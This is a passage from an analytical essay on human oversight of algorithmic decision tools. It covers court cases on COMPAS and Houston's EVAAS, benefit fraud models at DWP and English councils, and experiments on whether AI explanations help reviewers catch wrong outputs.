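The missing validation study is the easiest gap to fill. Northpointe's secrecy did not prevent one, because a state only has to compare old scores with later offences. New York published such a study in 2012. California's 2010 study found that the general reoffending scale reached the conventional standard of 0.70 but the violence scale did not. That result would give a judge there a specific reason to put less weight on the violence score. Wisconsin chose COMPAS for its corrections staff statewide in 2012 and still had no study of its own when the court ruled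 four years later.

### The Houston teachers

Houston's school district used EVAAS, a private model from the software company SAS, in decisions about dismissing teachers. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the model compared the test-score growth of a teacher's pupils with the state average. SAS then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved it, and used the ratio to assign one of five ratings.

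Suppose a teacher's pupils fall 4.2 points short of average growth and the standard error is 2.1. The ratio is −2.00, so she is rated "below". If wrongly linking one weak pupil to her class increases the shortfall to 4.3 points, the ratio becomes −2.05 and she is rated "well below". The district's stated goal was to retain no more than 15 per cent of the teachers rated ineffective, so this error could decide whether she kept her job.

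The official who heard her case could not have checked the rating. SAS refused to give its code to either the district or the teachers, as Education Week (2017) also noted in its report on the settlement. The district admitted that it did not verify or audit the scores and did not pay anyone else to. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would, but tried and failed to reproduce the scores.

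Finding an error would not have been enough to get a score corrected either. The district told teachers that it could not recalculate one score without rerunning the analysis for the entire district, which would cost more and could change other teachers' scores. An error in one teacher's data could also affect everyone else's score, so a reviewer checking one score would have needed the data behind all of them. In the benefit office, a reviewer can resolve the case with just two payroll entries.

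Classroom observations might have given the official evidence independent of the scores, but the teachers alleged that supervisors had to align their observation ratings with those scores. The district denied this, and the court did not resolve the dispute.

In May 2017 the court let the teachers go to trial on their claim that the district denied them a fair process because they could not check their scores. It compared the teachers with two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests and could not run their own because the samples had been destroyed. It dismissed the other claims, including one that the scores were irrational, because the constitution allows a government to use blunt tools. The district settled that October and, according to the teachers' union AFT, agreed not to dismiss any teacher based on these scores while the teacher cannot independently test or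 challenge them.

The formula remained secret. The court had written that the right remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact. Houston's officials gained no new information from the case, but they no longer had to base dismissals on a number nobody could check.

### Secret weights in councils and insurance

English councils have bought software that scores applications for housing benefit and council tax support. A low-scoring applicant may only have to send copies of documents, while a high-scoring one may have to produce originals and receive phone calls or a home visit. Big Brother Watch's *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon* reports that a third of councils used such tools at one time. One supplier, Xantura, uses factors including age, gender, number of children, previous claims and type of neighbourhood, but does not disclose how much weight it gives each one.

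Xantura did give some councils profiles of the people in each risk band. High-risk applicants, for example, were typically couples aged 35 to 54, many of them out of work or working part-time. An officer who reads this profile still doesn't know why a particular couple scored high. She may even suspect the couple because they fit the profile, although it only describes who tends to end up in the band.

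Officers could raise a score in some circumstances but could not lower it, so they could correct a mistake only if it understated the applicant's risk. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that obtained the profiles through freedom of information requests, also found that many councils did not understand how the profiling worked. Its account includes no reply from Xantura.

Less is established about nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that predicts how many days of care a patient needs after leaving hospital. In a lawsuit that began in 2023, families allege that UnitedHealth used it to deny care without human review. The complaint also alleges that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. The first figure covers only the denials that were appealed, although many people have quoted it as the tool's error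 rate. On these numbers, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and we would know very little about whether the other 9,980 denials were correct.

HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* cites internal naviHealth documents that set staff a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted number of days. If the target applied to each patient, a reviewer would have less than five hours' leeway on a 20-day prediction. The newsletter is critical of insurers, and no court has yet decided whether the families' allegations are true.

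The rulings so far concern procedure. In February 2025 a judge let the breach-of-contract claims proceed. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, according to the National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer’s Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026). The article says the court refused requests for financial data on the naviHealth acquisition and for details of staff incentives, but HEALTH CARE un-covered says UnitedHealth must disclose the savings that motivated the acquisition. The National Law Review's version is probably more reliable, because it goes through the ruling request by request. Over the summer the case moved towards a decision on whether it can become a class action, but the court had not yet decided when the newsletter appeared. The March order makes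 the documents available to the families' lawyers but not to the people who review claims.

### What the Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires

European law offers a faster route in principle, but only to the person affected. A mobile phone company refused a woman in Austria a contract costing €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. A court there suspected that the real calculation had been different. Dun & Bradstreet said it did not have to tell her more because the information was a trade secret.

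The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that a customer whose credit is assessed automatically can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles applied to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. She also has a separate right to see the data, so she can check whether they are accurate.

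A company that claims a trade secret must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the person's need to understand and challenge the decision against the harm of disclosure, and may order the company to release all or part of the information. The person must receive at least some information. The body must decide case by case, so Austria may not keep a rule that normally denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. In *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the law firm A&O Shearman expects further questions about when and how companies should consult the authorities, and more work for the authorities.

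Under the ruling, the right to an explanation belongs to the person whose data the company used, not to the reviewer, and it applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. The explanation may still help a reviewer indirectly. Someone who learns that an old address lowered her score can point this out when she asks for human review, and a company that has to write explanations for customers could also show them to its staff. But the process can take years. The Austrian court found in the woman's favour in October 2019, more than five years before the European court clarified what the company owed her.

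### Would it do harm to tell only the reviewers?

Vendors and agencies defend secrecy mainly as a way to protect investment, prevent gaming and maintain security. These arguments are much stronger against publishing information than against sharing it with reviewers who have promised confidentiality.

Houston's lawyers were defending SAS's investment when they argued that the constitution did not entitle the teachers to put the company out of business. A rival with the formula could sell the same scores without paying to develop them. Reviewers are not rivals, but they may later work for one. If a score is a simple sum of ten weighted features, a reviewer who sees each feature's exact share in enough different cases can work out the formula. A vendor could reduce this risk by showing which features mattered most without giving exact shares. The reviewer of the doubled wage needs only the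 payroll entries, which reveal no weights.

The British Home Office refused to say which decisions its immigration tool makes recommendations about, arguing that migrants would game the tool by submitting false information to get a better result. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* replies that a list of the kinds of recommendation would not reveal how the tool arrives at them. To game the tool, an applicant has to learn what affects the recommendation and be able to change or fake it. Telling the official doesn't tell the applicant unless the official leaks it. Some features are also hard to fake, such as the criminal history on which COMPAS scores are largely based. Agencies may worry, as Allegheny County did, that staff will adjust the inputs, but confidentiality agreements do not address that.

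The Department for Work and Pensions has likewise refused to publish its fairness analysis of its Universal Credit models, saying that publication would undermine the models. But performance figures can help a reviewer while giving a fraudster almost nothing to use. Big Brother Watch reports that a pilot of a different tool, which selects housing benefit claims for review, found overpayments in 68 per cent of high-risk claims. In practice, only 34 per cent of full reviews have led to any change in payment. A council officer who knows only the pilot figure will expect about twice as many mistakes as there are.

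Publishing code could help attackers find weaknesses, and checking one person's score may require other people's data. An expert in the Austrian case proposed giving the woman a list of scores calculated under the same rule over a year so she could check her own. An auditor may need such a list or the code, but a reviewer deciding one case usually needs neither.

Confidentiality hinders reviewers too. If an official may not mention that the distance to a nursery raised a mother's score, she can't freely ask the mother about it. A narrower promise that keeps the weights secret but lets officials discuss the facts would avoid most of this problem.

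### What a contract could ask for

The Wisconsin and Houston judgments and Big Brother Watch's report don't quote the vendor contracts, so we can't tell whether these public bodies asked for more information and were refused, or never asked. The cases show what the buyers lacked, but not whether access clauses work elsewhere.

Houston had no affordable way to correct a single score. Its contract could have required SAS to recalculate disputed scores at its own expense within a fixed time, and to let an independent expert test the calculation under confidentiality. The benefit office in the invented example would instead need its vendor to supply each input with its source and date, and to report any fault it discovered in the data feed. The office would also benefit from the right to keep scores and compare them with outcomes, so that it could measure error rates itself.

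An agency has the most leverage before it signs a contract, while the vendor still wants the sale. The Houston settlement may strengthen the district's position in future purchases, because the district can't use a vendor's scores to dismiss anyone if the vendor refuses all testing. When the court ruled, the district had ended its contract with SAS but was still considering the company's model.

### How screens make it harder to disagree

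Suppose the benefit office has every payroll record and no vendor withholds anything, but the reviewer's screen shows only the score and the flag. To disagree, she first has to work out which inputs the software might have used. If the screen listed them, as the COMPAS report listed 21 answers, she could check them right away.

The records may also be in a separate system. Say a reviewer has 60 flags to check in a seven-hour day. If she needs six minutes to find the payroll entries for each flag and one minute to record her decision, the work fills the day. If the entries opened beside the score and took one minute to read, the same work would take two hours. Allegheny's screeners also looked up case histories in a separate data system.

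Delayed recalculation causes a different problem. If the office computes scores once a night, a reviewer who corrects the doubled wage in the morning will still see 0.82 all day. She can keep the claim open until tomorrow, or close it now and have the system record an override, even though the new score of 0.27 would have matched her decision. If her managers count overrides, she has a reason to wait, which delays the claim. Houston's refusal to recalculate single scores was a much more extreme version of the same problem. In Allegheny, however, workers could run a score again and see the result before deciding.

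The Home Office's immigration tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), makes it easier for officials to accept a recommendation than to reject it. Training materials mention recommendations on deportation, bail conditions and applications under the scheme for EU citizens. According to Privacy International, which obtained documents about the tool after a year of freedom of information requests, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have less time to change an accepted recommendation than a rejected one, so an official who notices a mistake after accepting may be too late to reverse it. This is a campaign group's reading of the documents, and it does not include figures on how often officials reject recommendations.

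Asking a reviewer to explain a rejection can reveal a fault in the tool and deter arbitrary decisions, but it takes time that the reviewer could spend checking. If the benefit officer with 60 flags rejects ten and needs four minutes to explain each, she loses 40 minutes and has to leave seven other claims unchecked. With one flag in five wrong, she will probably uphold one or two mistakes among those seven.

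Wisconsin's rule for judges is more balanced, since a judge who considers a COMPAS score must give independent reasons for the sentence even if she agrees with the score. Justice Abrahamson would also have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. An office with thousands of cases could require much less, such as a note of which record the reviewer checked before accepting a flag. At 20 seconds each, notes on the benefit officer's 50 acceptances would take about 17 minutes, almost enough time for three more payroll searches, but they would let a supervisor see whether anyone had looked at the payroll entries.

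## Are there good reasons to hide the score or its reasons from a reviewer?

Officials at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) check requests for money that a model has marked as risky. According to DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, they are not shown the risk rating or told that a model sent them the case. DWP describes withholding this information as one of its safeguards against bias and unfair treatment.

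An agency might withhold a score or its reasons from a reviewer because the score can bias how she reads the evidence, the reasons can leak to people who would game the system, or some inputs are sensitive data she doesn't need to see. These arguments support different kinds of secrecy. For example, an agency worried only about bias could show the reviewer everything after she has made up her mind.

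### Which model did DWP describe to Foxglove?

In 2021 the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People and Foxglove, a non-profit that challenges unfair uses of technology, set out to learn whether a secret algorithm was unfairly sending disabled people into fraud investigations. Three years later, Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reported that caseworkers do not see the risk score and receive a random mix of high- and low-scoring cases. It did not name the algorithm.

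Foxglove was very probably describing the Universal Credit Advances model. DWP's own documents attribute the hidden score and the mixed cases to that model, and the department's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), calls it the only machine-learning model DWP was using at scale. The campaign's earlier legal letter, according to Foxglove, concerned the General Matching Service. Currie and Spring's *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (2025) found from DWP's answers to freedom of information requests that this service investigates mismatches in claims. But the final update on the campaign's fundraising page, the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People's *Help us fight the DWP's secret benefits algorithm* (2021), describes an algorithm that gives risk scores to people claiming Universal Credit.

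Some details of Foxglove's account don't match the Advances model. Foxglove wrote that the algorithm scores each person claiming a benefit and that a caseworker reviews every case. The Advances model scores only requests for an advance, which is a loan to cover costs until the first Universal Credit payment, and DWP approves some of these requests automatically. Foxglove also concluded that the score does not appear to control investigations, but the assurance it quotes from DWP was that the score does not influence "any other fraud and error activity". The model determines which requests for an advance an official has to check.

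### Does a score distort the reading of a file?

Suppose an applicant's surname is spelled differently on his tenancy agreement and his claim. An official who hadn't seen a score might take this for a typing error, but one who had just seen a score of 0.90 might suspect that the agreement was forged. The score would then count against him twice, first by sending his claim to the official and then by changing how she read the agreement. Radiologists who saw AI predictions double-counted evidence in a similar way.

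DWP also refers a random sample of requests that the model rates as low-risk, so that officials cannot assume every case is suspicious. How much this helps depends on the share of referrals that are low-risk. If it were only five in 100, an official who suspected every applicant would rarely be proved wrong.

DWP does not publish the mix of high- and low-risk requests. It says that it measures the model's performance by combining random samples of both "in equal proportions". Officials confirm fraud 2.9 times as often among high-risk requests as in this combined sample, according to DWP. The sample can't be half high-risk and half low-risk, because the ratio could then be at most 2. DWP probably takes the same fraction of each group, or adjusts the figures afterwards. Either way, "in equal proportions" does not mean that half of an official's cases are low-risk.

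Hiding the score has another advantage that DWP does not mention. The department trains the model on the outcomes of past requests. If officials saw the scores and tended to refuse high-scoring applicants, a retrained model would partly learn to repeat its own earlier scores. Officials who have not seen the scores provide a more independent check.

The main objection to hiding the score is that it can also improve a reviewer's judgement, as it seems to have done in the randomised trial in Colorado. An official without a score can't give the riskiest requests more of her time. If she doesn't know that a model exists, she also can't report that it keeps sending her the same harmless kind of case. DWP could find the pattern in her decisions, but only if it looked.

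New York City's child-welfare agency uses a model with 279 variables to pick out families for closer scrutiny. According to an investigation by the newsroom The Markup, the agency also doesn't tell its caseworkers about the model. This secrecy may protect their judgement less than it seems to, because a caseworker who notices extra scrutiny of a family may guess that the case was marked as high-risk. Giving some low-risk families the same scrutiny would make this harder to guess, but those families would have to put up with it.

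### Could reasons leak to fraudsters?

Gaming is a real problem for advances. Currie and Spring note that in 2019 DWP found people sharing advice on social media about how to obtain them fraudulently. If officials could see that a recently opened bank account had raised a score, one of them might tell an applicant, and later fraudsters would then use older accounts.

In its data protection assessment of the model, DWP argues that disclosure would show criminals what data and controls it uses. It makes this argument to explain why it did not consult the people whose data it processes. It does not suggest that officials would leak anything, and a leak would matter only if it told a fraudster something he could not find out himself.

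A dishonest applicant could already learn a little by making several requests with different details and comparing the delays, since DWP lets people apply again after a refusal. DWP usually pays on the same day if no fraud control has flagged the request. If the model has referred the request and an official has approved it, the median delay is one day. The applicant could not tell whether the model or another fraud control was responsible, because the median delay is the same for both. A leaked list of reasons would be much more useful to him, so the risk is real.

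An agency can reduce it by giving the official something to check without revealing the model's weights. The instruction "Confirm the tenancy" would direct her to the right document without disclosing how much the tenancy affected the score. It might still make her suspicious of the tenancy, so the agency would have to include similar instructions in some low-risk cases.

Some people outside the department have already learned more about the model than the department's own officials. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, reported in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that DWP had shown it classified information about the model. The IMA concluded that nationality is not a risk factor in the model, but could not publish the details. The public knows far less. In *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Trendall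 (2026) counted 17 fields in the transparency record where DWP had withheld information.

### Does the reviewer need every input?

A model may use facts about health, a former partner or a criminal record that have nothing to do with what the reviewer is checking. Feature attributions can expose these facts even if she never opens the records. An official who needs only proof of an applicant's address would learn about his medical history from a line reading "psychiatric treatment +0.08". DWP's data protection assessment gives a legal basis for using special categories of data, which include health data, but the list of inputs is redacted in the published version, so outsiders can't tell whether the Advances model uses such data.

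The privacy argument is strong when the input is correct, but if the psychiatric record belongs to another man with the same name, the official can't discover the mistake unless she can see the record. The agency could allow a specially authorised colleague to check sensitive records, or let the applicant check his own. It should also ask why the model needs a fact that the reviewer does not. Dutch officials could not object to the childcare model's use of citizenship because they could not see it.

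Leaving out a sensitive input does not guarantee equal treatment either. The IMA accepted that nationality is not a risk factor in the Advances model, yet the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. Other features must differ between the two groups.

### A fair review of a skewed selection

Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier fairness analysis, released to the Public Law Project, had found disparities linked to age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP's 2025 assessment covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares groups by how often the model referred them and how often officials then refused the advance. A value of 1 means no difference from the comparison group.

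| Group | Compared with | Chance of referral | Chance of refusal once referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People over 65 were 49 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but they made up only 0.1 per cent of the data. The low referral rate for people reporting an illness is some reassurance for the Manchester campaigners, though DWP warns that a reported illness is not the same as a legal disability.

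To see what the nationality figures can mean for honest applicants, suppose that UK and non-UK nationals each make 10,000 requests, and the model refers 100 from UK nationals and 227 from non-UK nationals. The officials see no scores and make no mistakes. They find that 30 per cent of referrals in each group are fraudulent, so they refuse 30 UK nationals and 68 non-UK nationals. The other 70 UK nationals and 159 non-UK nationals are honest but have to wait while they are checked. More than twice as many honest non-UK nationals as UK nationals are therefore delayed, even though the officials decide every case correctly.

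Hiding the score can help officials judge each file more fairly, but it can't change those numbers, because the model chooses the files before an official opens them.

DWP argues that referral rates may differ because fraud is unevenly distributed, and that fraudsters lie about their circumstances. This could explain the nationality figures, since officials refused referred requests from both groups at about the same rate. But the department treated the gap in referrals as a reason to retrain the model, so the disparities may have changed since.

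DWP was less critical of the figures for couples, calling them a "good" outcome because couples were less likely both to be referred and to be refused. But the gap between couples and single people was much larger for refusals than for referrals. If a given number of requests from single people led to 100 referrals and 30 refusals, the same number from couples would lead to 83 referrals and six refusals. Officials would therefore check 77 honest requests from couples, compared with 70 from single people, even though they find far less fraud among couples.

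In all these comparisons, a referral counts as correct if an official refused the advance, even if the refusal was wrong. Officials can't see the score, but they review all the available information about an applicant, which may reveal their age or nationality. If officials were harsher on non-UK nationals, the refusal figures would make the model look more accurate for that group than it is.

The typical delay for an honest applicant is short, although a day can matter to someone who needs the money for food. The gains are also modest. Schofield told MPs in a letter (*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, 2025) that officials had refused about 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, directly saving less than £5 million.

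DWP is testing a machine-learning model that would choose existing Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether payments are correct. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab which found that only 21 per cent of such reviews find a payment error. A better model could reduce the number of reviews that find no error, but it could also concentrate those that remain on particular groups. The lab says earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants.

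DWP has promised that staff will make every decision. IBTimes UK does not report whether they will see a score, but hiding it would not help people selected by mistake. The department would have to compare how often reviews find errors in each group, and review some randomly chosen claims to see what the model misses.

### Judging first and seeing the score afterwards

An agency can keep a score from influencing a reviewer's first reading of a file by showing it only after the reviewer has recorded an initial judgment. Forensic scientists call this approach sequential unmasking. A DNA analyst, for example, interprets the crime scene sample and writes down her conclusions before she sees the suspect's profile, so that the profile can't influence how she reads a faint or ambiguous result.

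In the invented benefit office, the reviewer would read the payroll entries and record a decision before the screen showed the score of 0.82. If she had decided to close the claim, the high score would give her a reason to look again. If she then changed her decision, the office would have a record of both and could later check whether such changes were improvements.

Allegheny's screeners and Douglas County's teams also saw the score only after they had studied the case. Showing the score late is only a partial safeguard unless workers commit to a decision first, because an unspoken opinion can shift without anyone noticing. If workers wrote down their first decision, researchers would see every change of mind without the videos they needed in Douglas County.

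The method takes extra time, and it can't hide that someone selected the case. People may also cling to their first judgement. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found that when people initially disagreed with an AI that was right, they adopted its answer only 34 per cent of the time. When the AI was wrong and they had been right, they kept their answer 80 per cent of the time.

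### Combining independent judgements

Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI judge each case separately, without the person ever seeing the AI's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. The researchers tested this by reanalysing more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis, fake videos and predictions of rearrest. They paired people who had judged the same case without AI and calculated what the outcome would have been under this scheme.

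The separate judgements were more accurate than those of AI-advised people in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. They were also more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons with people who saw an explanation as well as the AI's answer. The second person had to step in for 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, so an agency would need considerably more staff time.

The method gained accuracy by accepting more of the AI's answers, right or wrong. When the AI was right, the separate judgements were correct 10.4 percentage points more often than the judgements of people with advice. When it was wrong, they were correct 11.9 points less often. Overall accuracy rose because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time.

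This would be a poor trade for the invented benefit office, where 800 of every 1,000 flags are right and upholding a wrong flag is four times as bad as closing a right one. If the same percentages applied there, the office would correctly uphold about 83 more flags per 1,000 but wrongly uphold about 24 more. It would make more correct decisions overall, but the 24 extra mistakes would be as bad as closing about 95 right flags, which outweighs the 83 gained.

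The office would also have to ensure that the two judgements were independent. If the first reviewer and the model both relied on the doubled wage of £2,800, they would probably agree that the man had been overpaid, and no second person would look at the claim.

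## Do explanations help reviewers catch wrong outputs?

An explanation helps a reviewer catch a wrong output if it gives her a quick way to check that output. Most explanations researchers have tested did not provide one, and in some experiments people who saw them accepted more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong.

### How software computes a feature attribution

A common method uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it. The software starts from the baseline score, adds a case's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the score. It uses typical values from other cases for the features it hasn't yet added. A feature's effect can depend on which others have already been added, so the software averages that effect over every possible order.

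Suppose another claim in the invented benefit office scores 0.72, and the baseline is 0.20. The model uses three features: the gap between declared and reported earnings, a recent change of job and the length of the claim. The gap alone would raise the score from the baseline to 0.50, the new job alone to 0.26, and the two together to 0.68. The length of the claim always adds 0.04.

| Order in which the software adds the features | Earnings gap | New job | Length of claim |
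|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, job, length | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Gap, length, job | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Length, gap, job | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Job, gap, length | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Job, length, gap | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Length, job, gap | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| **Average, which is the feature's share** | **0.36** | **0.12** | **0.04** |

The shares add up to 0.52, the difference between 0.20 and 0.72. Three features have only six possible orders, but no computer could work through every order of the 315 features in Rotterdam's model. Software for large models therefore uses shortcuts or a sample of orders.

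Images need a slightly different method. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) made one of the heatmaps for their experiments by blacking out one small square of a picture at a time and recording how much the model's score changed. They then coloured the picture to show which areas had changed the score most.

### What the shares leave out

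The attribution shows the reviewer what moved this score, but not what the score would be without the earnings gap. She might subtract the gap's share and expect 0.36, but the model would give 0.30, because the new job counts for less when there is no gap.

The shares also depend on the baseline. If the office compared this claimant only with others who had recently changed jobs, the baseline would be 0.26. The new job's share would then be zero and the gap's share would rise to 0.42, even though the claim and its score would be the same.

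As with the doubled wage, the shares would be the same whether the input was true or false. Even if the gap is real, a large share shows only that the gap counted heavily in the model's output, not that the office overpaid him.

### Seeing the model and missing the bathrooms

Some explanations show how the whole model works rather than how each input contributed to one score. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this helps people notice mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. Some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw the same predictions without the formula.

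The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. Participants who saw a formula with two features were better at guessing what the model would predict. On ordinary flats, they did not follow its predictions more closely, although doing so would have made them more accurate.

The last two flats were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and its prediction was far too high. People who were shown the formula could have spotted this mistake, but they stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who were not shown it. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, had the same result.

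Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. So in the fourth experiment, with 800 people, they warned some participants that the flat had an unusual number of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those who were warned corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. Among those who weren't warned, people who saw the formula again did worse than people who didn't.

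The harm also disappeared in the third experiment, in which 999 people estimated every price before they learned there was a model. This fits the case for letting reviewers judge first, but the experiment also changed which earlier estimate people saw when they gave their final answer. The evidence for the warning is stronger because the researchers assigned it at random. An office using such a warning would need software to recognise unusual cases, which is harder than identifying a flat the researchers had invented.

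### More acceptance, right or wrong

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge whether reviews were positive and answer logic questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. When shown explanations, people accepted more of the AI's answers, right or wrong, and became no more accurate overall. If the AI had been much more accurate than the participants, explanations that merely persuaded them to accept every answer would have raised their accuracy without helping them spot wrong ones.

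Professionals can have the same difficulty. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a model deliberately biased, for example, towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw a heatmap of the areas the model had relied on. The heatmaps should have exposed the bias, because they highlighted areas irrelevant to the disease.

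Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points when shown alone and by 9.1 points when shown with heatmaps. The improvement of about two points was not statistically significant, with a margin of error from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The heatmaps may therefore have helped a little, but they clearly did not restore the clinicians' original accuracy.

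*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Explanations made no significant difference to this gap. However, the experiments with and without explanations also differed in task, AI and participants, so the comparison could miss explanations that work well in particular settings.

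### Mazes with visible mistakes

Suppose an AI picks which of four exits leads out of a large maze. To check the answer alone, a reviewer has to solve the maze. If the AI also highlights its route, the reviewer only needs to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) used such mazes to test whether people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. Its five experiments, with 731 people, simulated an AI whose accuracy was usually 80 per cent. When the AI's answer was wrong, its route always crossed a wall.

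The highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help in the 25 by 25 mazes too, and suggest that these were still too easy for the route to save much work.

The form of the explanation also mattered. When the researchers described the route in words ("left, up, right") instead of drawing it, people over-relied about as much as those who saw only the answer. When they coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. Each person saw only three wrong answers, so the true rate may not be zero, but people evidently reject an answer once they can see it is wrong.

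In another experiment, people over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. This suggests that over-reliance is not simply a fixed weakness of human thinking.

Vasconcelos and colleagues think the effort of checking also explains many earlier disappointing results. Reading an AI's explanation of a logic question can take as much effort as reading the question. In a study where people estimated the calories in a meal, the explanation listed the ingredients with their calories, but judging each figure was about as hard as judging the whole meal.

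In the benefit office, a link from the earnings gap to the payroll entries could serve the same purpose as the highlighted route, because the reviewer would not have to search for each record. If she read the entries correctly, she would catch every duplicated wage, but not a mistake that doesn't show up in the payroll. The link may help her more than the gap's share of 0.36.

### Explanations of logic questions

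The most encouraging result so far comes from Cohen and colleagues, who gave 80 university students ten questions each from the law-school test. ChatGPT-5 answered each question, and the researchers chose questions so that it was right on six and wrong on four. One group of 20 students saw only ChatGPT-5's answers, and another group also saw its written reasoning.

| | Answer only | Answer and the AI's reasoning |
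|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that students corrected | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Right answers that students rejected | 37.5% | 10.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% |

When an AI is right 60 per cent of the time, overrides improve accuracy only if the share of its wrong answers that reviewers correct is more than 1.5 times the share of its right answers that they override. The ratio was 0.7 for students who saw only the AI's answers, so they would have been more accurate if they had accepted every answer. It was 4.4 for students who also saw the AI's reasoning, and they were 12.5 percentage points more accurate than the AI.

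The gain in accuracy is large and statistically significant. The evidence for a gain in error correction is less certain, because Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for both measures, and one may be a copying mistake. Even with the reasoning, students corrected fewer than half of the wrong answers.

A third group saw explanations by human experts from the study by Bansal and colleagues and was right 55.5 per cent of the time. An explanation in words is therefore not enough by itself. Perhaps ChatGPT's reasoning was easier to compare with the question, or its faults were easier to see. Cohen and colleagues did not measure how much effort checking took, so the result is compatible with the account based on effort but is not a test of it.

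### Explanations that reassure

The same researchers got a different result with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing picture in a pattern. Twenty-seven master's students gave an answer, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw either a heatmap or a written explanation. They could change their answers at each stage.

| | Before AI | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
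|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The explanation made the students more confident but no more accurate. When the AI's answer was wrong, 34 per cent of the students' answers were right before they saw the explanation, and the same share were right afterwards. A larger experiment with 100 students also found no significant benefit from either kind of explanation. To check a written explanation, a student has to find each shape it describes in the pattern and work through the rule again, which may take as much effort as solving the puzzle.

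In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), hospital staff liked the explanations that came with an AI's scheduling suggestions, but accepted about as many suggestions without them. The researchers built a prototype that suggested changes to a ward's shift plan, such as giving a nurse the day off when it forecast too many staff. Sixteen people, 12 of whom drew up shift plans in their jobs, each considered six suggestions with explanations and six without. They accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, and were about equally confident in both cases.

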